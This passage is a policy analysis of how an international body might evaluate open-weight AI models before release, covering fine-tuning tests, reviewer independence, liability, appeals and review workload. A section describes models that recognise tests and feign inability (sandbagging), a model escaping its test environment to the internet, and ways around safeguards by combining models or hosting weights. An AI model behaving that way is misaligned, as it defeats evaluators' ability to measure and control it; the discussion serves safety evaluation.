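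OpenAI also tested whether limiting gpt-oss's training data had made the model less dangerous. It had filtered out hazardous biology material and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without halving those datasets. This seems to conflict with the UK AI Security Institute's finding that filtering is far more effective than defences added later, but the two results may be compatible because a model can still learn a lot from half the data. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering out whole areas of science gives more durable protection than filtering niche topics, and that the results depend on how the filtering is done. Reviewers should therefore test what a filter achieved, not just confirm that the developer used one.

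### What the outside reviewers could change

OpenAI asked three outside parties to criticise its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from a fine-tuned o4-mini, and answered their questions for an hour. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 they marked as urgent.

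The review improved the tests. METR (2025) had asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA, which was especially important because o3 had beaten the experts on the other three biology evaluations but not on this one. An earlier version of ProtocolQA overstated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. OpenAI also added training data closer to that test, because the fine-tuned model might otherwise have done badly only because it hadn't been trained on similar tasks.

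OpenAI accepted the reviewers' recommendations only if it could carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says this did not change its conclusions, although OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

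METR's main remaining complaint was about the threshold, and it asked for clear criteria for when a model counts as High in biology. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders could therefore check how OpenAI had measured the model but not whether the result was close to the threshold. An international body could avoid this problem by publishing its threshold before it sees a candidate model's results. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR's own table lists eight.

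### How OpenAI decided to release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach the High level in biology or hacking. The company also concluded that gpt-oss would add little to what existing open-weight models could do. Wallace and colleagues say the results were only part of the basis for the decision to release.

The comparison with other open models changed during testing. At first OpenAI mainly used DeepSeek R1-0528, which SecureBio found generally weaker than the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking were released, and OpenAI's follow-up tests found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. These releases by other companies made it easier to justify releasing gpt-oss, although it was no less capable than before. A treaty that used this kind of comparison would have to fix the date on which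 existing models are counted. Otherwise a developer could wait for a rival's release and then submit the same model again.

The comparison was also uneven because OpenAI did not fine-tune the Chinese models for harm or give them the same tools as gpt-oss. It therefore underestimated what an attacker could do with the Chinese models and overstated how much gpt-oss added. Correcting for this would strengthen the case for the release.

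Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a rule based only on what a model adds has a serious flaw. If each new open-weight model were allowed to beat the best existing one by two points on some test of dangerous ability, open models could be 20 points stronger after ten releases without any developer breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend also considering a model's absolute level of danger. Under the treaty with a compute cap described earlier, the review body could sensibly start by comparing a model with public ones, but it would also need an upper limit on dangerous ability.

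### How rare such tests are

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argued that existing evaluations mostly suit closed models and miss the distinct risks of open weights. They proposed four criteria for "proportional evaluation" and reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none.

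This doesn't mean that most of the 37 families were dangerous, since some may have been too weak to cause serious harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also reports that testing under malicious fine-tuning is uncommon, citing the RAND study among its evidence. It adds that researchers still don't know how to rigorously estimate the worst a modified model could do.

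If a treaty required worst-case tests, most developers would have to do something new. OpenAI already had a strong training system, biology datasets made with outside specialists, and staff who knew how to use them. A small laboratory would have few of these things, so the review body would often have to do the fine-tuning itself, and would need staff skilled enough to work at a leading AI company.

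The tests would also have to cover more than fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers consider a range of later versions, since people can also edit a model's weights directly, compress it, merge it with another model or train a smaller model on its outputs. According to the framework, current built-in safeguards typically fail in at least one of these versions. No reviewer could try every combination, but a body that published a standard set of modifications would make its results comparable across models. The UK AI Security Institute's example checklist for summarising how a developer manages the risks of an open release could be a starting point for the paperwork.

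### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI has tested a series of Chinese open-weight models, including these from DeepSeek and Moonshot, each after release:

| Model | What CAISI found |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (released November 2025) | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
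| DeepSeek V4 Pro (tested April 2026) | About eight months behind the leading models |
| Kimi K3 | Better at developing exploits than GLM-5.2, with a score of 32% |

CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* describes a US evaluation that compared DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models were already in wide use when the evaluation took place. CAISI reported that downloads had risen by more than 1,000% since January, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results could still help a company choose between suppliers.

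The test of Kimi K3 gives reviewers more information about what a downloader might do. Developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) takes several steps, and CAISI reports the number of tasks in which each model reached each step. A pass rate would be zero both for a model that failed immediately and for one that stopped just before the end, even though a skilled person could finish the second model's work.

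Tests of a model's refusals are less useful when its weights are open. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. It also seemed harder to trick with clever prompts than other Chinese open-weight models. But as CAISI noted, anyone who hosts the model can get around its safeguards, so these results are weak evidence of how it would behave when an attacker runs it.

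A Chinese developer might also doubt that CAISI is neutral. The US government's AI Action Plan requires federal evaluation of foreign AI systems, and the first report compared prices and popularity as well as security. The measurements could still be accurate. But because outsiders could not check an international body's results before release, the body would need testers from more than one country and a mandate limited to dangerous abilities.

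CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is longer than the UK institute's estimates for hacking, but CAISI measured one model across many subjects. If a treaty referred only to "the gap", governments might not agree on its size.

### When institutes test the same model together

Government institutes from several countries have tested the same models to see whether their results agree. They work through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In its first joint exercise, members tested one model on two software platforms, Inspect and Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese developer), and recorded their methods so they could compare them. Their first lesson was that small differences in method can greatly affect results.

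The number of attempts shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of solving a hacking task each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. One country gives it a single attempt, another gives it five, and a third gives it 12:

1 attempt: 20%

5 attempts: 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

12 attempts: 1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 93%

If the treaty set the danger threshold at 50%, the first country would pass the model and the other two would not, even though all three agreed on everything the model did. Prompts, tools and time limits can have similar effects. The treaty would have to specify all of these for its threshold to be definite.

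Test results can also vary with the language used. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led an exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). In a third exercise, published in July 2025, the institutes tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. The UK AI Security Institute reports that agents behaved safely about 40% of the time in English, slightly more often than in other languages overall. But for some models and risks there was no difference, and for others agents behaved less safely in English. A country that tested only in its own language could therefore reach a different conclusion from its neighbour, even if neither made a mistake.

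The type of task seems to matter even more. When the models had tools, the highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. The best pass rates in an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations were around 99%. The two exercises used different models and questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model can seem safe in conversation and still behave unsafely when it has tools.

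The institutes also looked at the quality of the AI models that graded the answers. Two testers can collect identical answers and still report different results if their graders mark them differently. For the long biology questions, OpenAI used a model as grader and had a trusted biosecurity expert check its marks. An international body could send all members the same sample of answers and measure how much the members' marks differ before relying on any of them.

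Most of this joint work tested whether models follow safety rules, which is less relevant to open weights than what the models can do. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, did run hacking tests in the third exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). A bigger limitation is that the Australian department's list of participants in the language exercise includes neither the United States nor China, and a review body would have to get testers from those two countries to agree.

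### Improvements after the test

A capability evaluation measures one version of a model with the tools available at the time. OpenAI's model card says its hacking results are probably lower bounds, because better software around the model or better elicitation could raise them substantially. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* argues more generally that fine-tuning, tools and other later improvements make current results hard to interpret and future ones hard to predict.

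Giving a model more attempts doesn't always improve its results. OpenAI had several copies of the fine-tuned model answer biology questions and took the most popular answer, which did not improve the scores. In hacking, repeated attempts helped, but slowly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges, the model would need about 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one attacking a live network would probably be noticed first. Testers can reasonably discount some theoretical improvements if they explain which attackers could use them.

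Open models have also improved quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, before users had received the updates. This task differs from OpenAI's tests on simulated networks, but the result is much closer to a real attack than anything gpt-oss managed in 2025. A test that measures only whether a model can find unknown flaws would miss this danger, because Firefox's developers had already found and published these flaws.

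The people who modify a model may also be more capable than the testers assumed. METR points out that OpenAI's assumptions about attackers left out a biology company that retrains gpt-oss for its own purposes and publishes the result. A novice could download that version without having the company's skill or money. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that approval of the original model therefore cannot carry over to modified versions. A treaty could require new reviews of large modifications, but these would be hard to detect because public sites already host millions of models, many of them variants of a much smaller number of originals.

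### Models that recognise a test

Test scores depend on what a model does during the test, which may differ from what it can do. On the long biology questions, the released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts. The model refused openly, so the testers could easily see why it scored so low. A model that recognised the test and gave plausible wrong answers would be much harder to catch, because its score would look like ordinary inability. Wallace and colleagues do not mention this possibility in their list of limitations.

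A developer could also cause the problem deliberately, which is one reason to keep the questions secret. Tasks that resemble ordinary work would help too. Testers with access to the weights can also train the model further, rewarding it for good answers. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning and other modifications brought out harmful abilities that a model did not show at first. Reviewers therefore have good reason to insist on fine-tuning even when a model's initial scores look harmless, although fine-tuning cannot prove that no hidden ability remains.

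Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. A model with a web browser may find published solutions to its test, so OpenAI blocked the sites that carried them and checked its biology runs for cheating. The test environment can fail too, as it did when Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet. A review body would need to read the full logs of its tests, because it could not tell from a score alone whether the model had followed the rules.

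### Models used together

A reviewer would normally test a candidate model alone, but an attacker can combine it with other models. A closed model with good judgement might plan a project while an open one handles the steps the closed one refuses. Wallace and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that combining gpt-oss with other language models could have raised its performance.

One of OpenAI's reviewers proposed measuring the combined performance of open and closed models by using one to fill in where the other refused. OpenAI declined because closed models rarely refused its biology questions, most of which were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. That is a fair reason to think the test would have shown little, but it also means the questions could not measure the danger of combining models. A body that wanted to measure that danger would need real hazardous questions and much tighter security.

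An open-weight model can also help an attacker without answering any dangerous question. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. They might then get harmful help from a closed model, which a test of the open model's own abilities would not detect.

The number of possible combinations grows quickly. If a candidate were combined with the 37 families in the RAND review, testers would have 37 pairs and 666 groups of three to examine. They could reasonably test only a few combinations with the strongest available models. But those models will change after the release, so a pair that was harmless at the time of review may be more dangerous a year later.

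## Who bears the cost of a wrong result

Reviewers can test only some of the ways people might modify or combine models, so they will sometimes misjudge whether a model is safe. If they clear a dangerous model, it can harm people in any country, including countries that never joined the treaty, and nobody can recall the copies. If they hold back a safe model, the developer, its users and its home state bear the loss until the review body lifts the hold.

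Approving a dangerous model is also a more visible error than holding back a safe one. After a serious attack, investigators may identify the model and ask who approved it, but nobody can easily show what people would have done with a model they never received. Officials who want to protect their careers therefore have a reason to hold back too many models. The developer's home government may instead favor approving too many, because much of the harm from a wrongly approved model would occur abroad.

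### When a hold is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a candidate model is dangerous, given everything the testers know. Let *R* be the loss from releasing a dangerous model and *B* the loss from holding a safe one, counting losses to everyone. Releasing the model has an expected cost of *p* × *R*, and holding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *B*. The review body should hold the model when releasing it would cost more:

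*p* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, which is the same as *p* > *B* ÷ (*R* + *B*)

If *R* is nine times *B*, the body should hold any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. If *R* is 99 times *B*, the threshold falls to 1%.

An invented example shows how this works with an imperfect test. Suppose developers submit 100 candidates, of which 5 are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and clears 90% of the safe ones. On average, the results are:

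| | Fail the test | Pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 dangerous models | 4 | 1 |
| 95 safe models | 9.5 | 85.5 |

Only 4 of the 13.5 models that fail (about 30%) are dangerous, because safe models are much more common. Holding back every model that fails prevents four dangerous releases but also holds back 9.5 safe models. This is worthwhile if the harm from releasing a dangerous model (*R*) is more than about 2.4 times the harm from holding back a safe one (*B*).

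One of the 86.5 models that pass is dangerous. Holding all of them would prevent that one release but add 85.5 false holds. If *R* exceeds 85.5 times *B*, even a pass does not justify release, and the treaty would in effect ban open-weight models. The test therefore affects the decision only when the ratio of *R* to *B* is between about 2.4 and 85.5.

Suppose the testers instead made the test stricter, so that it caught 95% of dangerous models but cleared only 70% of safe ones. On average, it would let through 0.25 dangerous models instead of 1 and hold 28.5 safe models instead of 9.5. The stricter test is better only if *R* is more than about 25 times *B*.

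For a model that helps hackers, the ratio could plausibly fall in the range where testing is useful. For one that could help somebody start a pandemic, *R* might be thousands of times *B*. At 10,000 times, the body should hold any model with more than a 0.01% chance of being dangerous. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the test would have to catch about 99.8% of dangerous models before a pass justified release. The body would be unwise to expect that of any current test. For the worst biological dangers, it would also need other evidence, such as proof that the developer had removed whole areas of biology from the training data.

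### How public models and short holds change the answer

*R* includes only the harm that the release would add. Suppose *R* would be 50 times *B* if no comparable model were public. The body should then hold a candidate that fails the test. But if a public model already makes 98% of that harm possible, *R* falls to *B*, and the same failed test no longer justifies a hold. *R* may stay above zero even if the two models are equally capable, since the new one could be cheaper to run or easier to modify.

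A false pass also weakens the case for holding other models with the same ability, because *R* is lower for them once a dangerous model is public. The first open-weight model to reach a dangerous ability therefore deserves the most caution. If a developer outside the treaty is about to publish an equally capable model, a hold prevents only the harm that would occur before then.

A temporary hold reduces *B*. If a model would be useful for a year before something better replaced it, a one-month hold loses roughly a twelfth of the benefit that a refusal would, or somewhat more if the first weeks after a launch are the most valuable. The shorter hold also prevents less harm, because the model is eventually released. In the example, if a month's warning let defenders prevent half the damage, a one-month hold on a model that passed would be worthwhile when *R* exceeded about 14 times *B*, compared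 with 85.5 times for a permanent hold. Time can also improve the estimate of *p*, as it did when the American biosecurity board reversed its advice on the bird flu papers.

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that decisions to block or release a model should have time limits and be as reversible as possible. With open weights, only a decision to block is reversible. But twelve one-month holds in a row would do as much harm as a refusal, so a treaty should probably require new evidence for each extension.

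### Suing an international body

People harmed by a model that wrongly passed review might want to sue the review body, but international organisations usually have immunity from national courts. The cholera epidemic that began in Haiti in 2010 shows how strong this protection can be. According to *Access to Justice for Victims of Cholera in Haiti*, it became the largest in the world, and epidemiological studies identified a UN base as its most likely source.

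Victims sued the UN in New York. The treaty on the UN's privileges protects it from every form of legal process unless it expressly waives its immunity. A trial court dismissed the case in January 2015, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2016 (Second Circuit, 2016). The immunity also protected the peacekeeping mission and two senior officials, according to a later order in a similar case, *LaVenture et al v. United Nations et al* (E.D.N.Y., 2017).

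The UN's immunity comes with a duty to offer victims another way to settle their claims. *Access to Justice* describes the obstacles that Haitian victims nevertheless faced. A review treaty should therefore set up the claims procedure and its funding when it grants immunity.

There is good reason to give a review body immunity, because otherwise a developer could sue the inspectors in its home courts until they cleared its model, and judges in every member state could second-guess the tests. But with immunity in place, the victims of a wrong result bear their own losses unless the treaty assigns those losses to someone else.

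Leaks raise the same issue. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the inspection organisation is not liable when its staff breach confidentiality. Its Director-General must discipline them and may waive their immunity in serious cases. A special commission considers breaches that involve both a member state and the organisation. Member states may also disclaim liability. For example, Australia's chemical weapons act (Australian Government, 1994) has a section headed "Australia not liable for acts or omissions of Organization etc."

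If a review body copied these rules and a tester leaked the weights of a model that had failed, the developer could not sue the body. It could perhaps sue the tester, but the tester could pay only a tiny part of the loss. The public would have a dangerous model in circulation even though the test had correctly identified the danger.

### Claims between governments

A victim's government could bring a claim against the developer's home state. Suttenberg (2016), writing about nuclear damage across borders, considers a German claim against France for clean-up costs. He thinks that Germany should win, but that the proceedings would probably be complicated and take years.

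A claim over an AI model would be harder to prove than one over a nuclear accident, where scientists can often trace radioactive contamination to a reactor. After a cyberattack, the injured state would have to show which model the attackers used and that they would have failed without it. The developer's state could also reply that it had followed the treaty and that the international body had approved the model. A treaty could make such claims easier by listing in advance the situations in which a state must pay, such as when it lets a developer publish a model that the body has said to hold back.

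### What happens when a drug regulator is wrong

National regulators also have some protection from lawsuits, but it is narrower. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the US Supreme Court considered an alleged false pass. In 1979 Kevan Berkovitz, a two-month-old baby, swallowed a dose of Orimune, a polio vaccine. He caught polio within a month and was left almost completely paralysed. His family sued the US government, alleging that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving the required test data and had later approved a batch they knew did not meet safety standards.

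American law bars claims over a federal agency's "discretionary" functions. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this exception protects only judgments based on public policy, rejecting the government's argument that it covers everything regulators do. If the law tells officials to obtain test data before granting a licence, they have no discretion to skip that step, and people can sue if they do. If officials assessed the vaccine but reached the wrong answer, the claim is barred only if the assessment involved policy judgment, and the justices left that question to the trial court. They were deciding only whether the case could proceed, so they did not rule on whether the officials were at fault.

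The justices contrasted this with a 1984 case about aircraft safety. The Federal Aviation Administration had chosen to check planes selectively because it had limited staff, and its inspectors could decide how much to trust each manufacturer. Those were policy judgments, so crash victims could not sue over them.

Under a similar rule, an AI regulator could be liable for skipping a mandatory fine-tuning test, but probably not for deciding how much effort to put into elicitation if the law left that open. This gives regulators a reason to prefer vague procedures. Treaty drafters should still specify the tests, because a fixed list also makes mistakes easier to find.

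Companies that lose sales because of a regulator's mistake also have trouble getting compensation. *Artegodan v Commission and Germany*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2012, concerned the slimming drug Tenuate Retard. In March 2000 the European Commission ordered member states to withdraw the drug's authorisation, and Germany did so in April. EU courts later annulled the order because the Commission had no power to make it. The drug returned to the German market in November 2003, more than three and a half years after Germany withdrew its authorisation.

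Artegodan, the manufacturer, claimed about €1.65 million and got nothing. The EU must pay damages for an unlawful act only if the act is a "sufficiently serious" breach of a rule meant to give individuals rights. The judges accepted that the rules on when to withdraw a drug protect manufacturers. But they found no serious breach, because doctors had come to agree that a treatment for obesity must work in the long term, and the evidence on this drug was unfavourable. They also held that public health takes precedence over economic considerations. Artegodan also had to pay the legal costs of its appeal.

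It is not clear that the withdrawal order was a mistake, since the judges thought the medical reasons for it were sound. But the case shows that a company can prove such an order unlawful and still bear the whole loss. Even a successful claim in 2012 would have come 12 years after the order, and an open-weight model would be obsolete long before that much time had passed.

### Private certifiers have less protection

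Ships need a certificate showing that they meet safety rules, and states often leave the inspections to private companies called classification societies. In 2006 the ferry *Al Salam Boccaccio '98* sank in the Red Sea, killing more than 1,000 people. It sailed under Panama's flag, and the Italian society Rina had certified it. Survivors and relatives sued Rina in Genoa, arguing that its work had caused the sinking. Rina replied that it had acted for Panama and shared Panama's immunity. But IISTL's *Classification societies are commercial* (2020), an article on a shipping-law blog, points out that the shipowner had chosen and paid Rina.

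In *LG and Others v Rina SpA and Ente Registro Italiano Navale* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a certifier is immune from suit only if it uses public powers. Rina had only checked whether a ship, which later sank, met rules chosen by Panama. If Rina withdrew a certificate, the law required the ship to stay in port, not any decision-making power of Rina's. The victims' case could therefore go ahead in Genoa, subject to that court's own checks. The ruling came 14 years after the sinking and decided where the victims could sue, but not whether Rina was at fault.

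An international review body might hire private laboratories to run some of its tests. Under the reasoning in the Rina case, a laboratory that only compared a model with a published threshold could be sued in the EU, even if the body that made the decision was immune. But a small testing company could not compensate the victims of a large attack, and fear of liability might make it fail every borderline model.

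Private testers would have an incentive to approve a model if its developer paid them. Sexton warns that private auditors could become rubber stamps for this reason. The incentive would be weaker if a levy on all developers funded the tests and the review body chose the tester.

### Making developers liable even after a pass

One way to assign the cost is to let victims sue the developer even if its model passed. This has precedent, since the Berkovitz family also sued the vaccine's manufacturer, which settled. The developer usually knows more about its model than a reviewer can learn in a few weeks. If a pass ended the developer's liability, the developer would have less reason to look for dangers the test might miss.

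Developer liability favours victims, as long as the developer can pay. It also favours large companies over small developers. A large company can buy insurance and spread the cost over many products, while a university group that gives its model away has no revenue to pay premiums or damages. Small developers could fairly object that they would have to stop publishing, leaving open models to a few rich firms. Sexton says a vetting system should not be so onerous that it deters responsible competition, and unlimited liability would probably deter it.

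It also seems harsh to make the original developer pay for everything a stranger does with a modified version. A better rule might make developers fully liable if they hid evidence, submitted a weakened model or skipped a required test. If the developer was honest and the model passed review, liability for later harm could be capped at an amount based on the developer's revenue. Victims would still need another source of compensation for losses above the cap.

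### A compensation fund

A fund could provide that money. The nuclear industry has a related arrangement, which the IAEA describes as a trade between victims and industry. Victims get prompt payment for a wide range of damage, without discrimination or long litigation. In return, the industry gets legal certainty, because all claims go to the plant's operator and one set of courts hears them.

An AI fund could pay people harmed by an approved model without requiring them to prove that the testers were careless. This would help victims in poor countries most, because few of them could afford to sue a foreign company. The fund could cover a wave of ransomware attacks but not a pandemic, so its existence would not justify accepting a higher risk of one.

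Compensating developers for false holds is more difficult. In the invented example, 4 of the 13.5 models that failed were dangerous, but the body does not know which, so it cannot pay only the developers of safe models. It could instead pay for delays beyond a fixed deadline, which are easy to verify. Mark and Scher note that the US Constitution might require the government to compensate a company that has invested heavily in a model if it restricts the model's release, though they leave the question open.

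The fund also needs contributors. If each of the 9.5 false holds cost $10 million and all 100 candidates shared the bill equally, each developer would pay $950,000 to submit a model, which a small laboratory could not afford. A levy based on revenue would answer that objection. If member governments financed the fund instead, taxpayers in poor countries would be compensating some of the world's richest companies. States without AI laboratories would object, and would have good grounds to insist that government money go only to victims.

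If the review body had to pay from its own budget for wrongly holding a model back, but was immune from claims over wrongly passing one, it would have a financial reason to approve too many models.

### A right of appeal with a deadline

An appeal helps developers, especially those with good lawyers and enough money to wait. The model has to stay on hold during the appeal, because released weights cannot be recalled if the appeal fails. A short deadline for deciding the appeal therefore matters more than damages awarded years later.

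Repeating the test would be a poor form of appeal. Suppose the 13.5 models that failed in the example go through a second, independent test of equal accuracy. It would clear 8.55 of the 9.5 safe models and 0.8 of the 4 dangerous ones. Releasing these models is worthwhile only if *R* is less than about 11 times *B*. An appeal panel would do better to look for new evidence, such as a flaw in the original test or a comparable public model that the testers overlooked.

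The panel also needs written reasons to examine, because nobody can contest a finding they have not seen. Sexton complains that the US government never explained its order against Fable 5.

Mark and Scher explain that American courts usually want a hearing before the government takes away a licence, with exceptions for emergencies such as seizing spoiled food. They expect courts to allow a similar exception for an AI model that poses an imminent danger. The government rarely needs this exception for an open-weight model under review, because the weights stay private while the panel meets.

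Developers will appeal if the review body holds a model, but nobody has the same incentive to appeal if it passes one. A treaty could give other member states perhaps ten days to object before publication. This would help states without laboratories, which would otherwise have no say over a model that could harm them. They would need to see enough of the evidence to make a serious objection, and the body would have to reject frivolous objections quickly so that rivals could not use them to delay a launch.

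### Approval or refusal by default

If a deadline passes without a decision, the treaty has to count the model as either approved or refused. Automatic approval, as in MIRI's annotated treaty, favours developers and puts the public at risk when reviewers are overworked. With automatic refusal, developers bear the delay to the public's benefit, but a hostile official can block a model by doing nothing and never has to give reasons.

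If the testers have learned nothing about a candidate in the example, its chance of being dangerous is still 5%. Under the decision rule, automatic approval then makes sense if *R* is less than 19 times *B*, and automatic refusal makes sense if it is more than that.

A treaty could set different defaults for different models. It could approve a candidate automatically when an equally capable model is already public, since *R* is then small. For a model with new abilities, the review body's silence could count as a refusal that the developer may appeal at once. Small developers would still object that an appeal costs money, so the body should pay for appeals that its silence causes.

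A developer could abuse automatic approval by answering questions slowly until the deadline passes, so the countdown should pause while the testers wait for information. But the body could then ask pointless questions to gain time, so the treaty should also limit the total length of the pauses.

### Leaving the final decision to the home state

Under this arrangement, the international body would test the model and give advice, but the developer's own government would decide. This favours states with large AI companies. It would also be the easiest to negotiate, since neither the United States nor China would have to let foreigners block its companies' products.

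The home state does not bear all the losses from a wrong result. If it bore all of *B* but only a tenth of *R*, and considered only its own interests, it would hold a model that failed the test only if *R* were more than about 24 times *B*. The right threshold for the world as a whole is 2.4 times. The home state could therefore approve many releases that harmed everyone else more than they benefited its own companies.

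States without AI laboratories would have the strongest objection. Their hospitals and banks would be exposed to attacks if a dangerous model were released, but they would have no part in the decision. Not all of these states want strict reviews, because many of their firms and universities depend on free models and would be hurt if reviewers in Washington or Beijing wrongly held one back. They have no way to get either loss counted in the decision.

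Giving them votes on a council would help, though it could create the opposite bias. A state with no AI companies and few users of open models has little to lose from a false hold, and might vote for one to please an ally. Requiring the council to give technical reasons would limit this.

A compromise would let the home state overrule a hold, provided it pays for any resulting damage abroad. Its share of *R* would then be closer to the whole, at least formally. Since claims between governments can take years, the state should have to put money into the victims' fund before its developer publishes the weights.

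## Whether review can keep pace with releases

An overworked review body would miss deadlines, and each time a model would either be released untested or be held back without a reason. How often the body missed deadlines would depend on how many models it received, how long each review took and how many testers it had. The number of models depends mostly on whether the treaty covers only developers' new models or also their later updates and copies modified by other people.

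### How many models would arrive

Paskov and colleagues reviewed 37 model families released over the 16 months to April 2026, or about 28 a year. A family is a set of related models that a developer releases under one name, such as the two sizes of gpt-oss.

That figure is a minimum. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes ten main releases between 27 January and 17 February 2026. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists 15 notable releases in the 29 days to 14 July, from a 556-million-parameter speech model to a 952-billion-parameter multimodal model. At that rate there would be about 190 a year. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 prominent open language models released since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, an average of 450 a year.

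The counts differ so much partly because one family can contain dozens of models. Lambert and Brand count 66 in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Willison (2025) listed six Qwen releases in the last 11 days of July 2025, including separate versions for general use, step-by-step reasoning and programming. Alibaba says it has released more than 460 Qwen models in all, according to Fortune (2026).

Modified copies are far more numerous. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* reported that Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, while Alibaba claims more than 300,000. Roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day through the first seven months of 2026, according to Hugging Face's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research. An undated table on Hugging Face breaks down an earlier total of 134,553 by type. About 70% were adapters, small files of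 extra weights that change a model's behavior when loaded alongside it. Fine-tuned copies made up 21% and compressed copies 7%. The whole site passed two million public models in 2025 after nearly doubling, according to Hugging Face (2026), so people added about a million in a year.

Some releases are hard to classify as either new or modified models. Raschka notes in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* that two of six notable models released in one week in the summer of 2026 started from another company's model. Cisco built one of them, Antares 1B, on a small IBM model and trained it for security work. The other, BTL-3, was an adapter for a Qwen model. A treaty would need a rule for whether Antares 1B counts as a new model or a modified one.

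### The workload

A result from queueing theory called Little's law gives the average number of models under review at any time. It equals the rate at which models arrive multiplied by the average time each one spends in review:

28 families a year × 30/365 of a year ≈ 2.3 under review at once

If each family led to five submissions, because of different sizes and later updates, the number would rise to about 11. The same calculation for the other counts gives:

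| What developers must submit | Arrivals a year | Under review at once, at 30 days each | At 90 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per family | 28 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| Five submissions per family | 139 | 11 | 34 |
| Notable releases of every type, at the mid-2026 rate | 189 | 16 | 47 |
| Prominent language models, as counted by Lambert and Brand | 450 | 37 | 111 |
| Modified versions of Qwen | 66,000–77,000 | 5,400–6,300 | 16,000–19,000 |

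These averages assume that the body finishes reviews as fast as submissions arrive. If developers submitted 28 model families a year and the body could review only 24, the backlog would grow by four a year. After three years, 12 families would be waiting, which is half a year's work.

Releases also come in bunches. If the body had three teams, each taking 30 days to review one model at a time, it could finish about 36 reviews a year, more than the 28 needed. But if the ten models that Raschka described in early 2026 had reached it on their actual release dates, the last one, Cohere's Tiny Aya, would have waited 69 days for a free team and received its result after 99 days. A body that promised an answer in 30 days would need extra testers who were idle for most of the year, or permission to put some models ahead of others.

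The review workload will probably grow. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#23)*, found in August that the number of companies making strong models was still increasing, although many observers had expected rising training costs to leave only a few.

### What the national institutes can handle

The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. By December 2025, it had tested more than 30 models in two years, or about 15 a year. That is roughly half the rate at which new open-weight families appear, and the institute's total includes closed models. But its staff also do research, so a body that only tested models could test more of them with the same number of people.

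Dividing the institute's current budget by 15 models gives £4.4 million per model. At that rate, reviewing 28 model families would cost about £120 million a year, and reviewing 139 submissions about £610 million. These are overestimates because the budget also pays for research, but reviewing every submission in full would probably still need a much larger organisation than any existing institute.

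There is less public information about how long a test takes. CAISI (2026), the American centre, finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. CAISI's full report gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so the write-up took at least nine more days. A 30-day review therefore looks feasible for a well-prepared team with one model. However, CAISI's testers could download GLM-5.2 freely, so they didn't have to arrange secure access to unpublished weights, and nobody could appeal against their findings.

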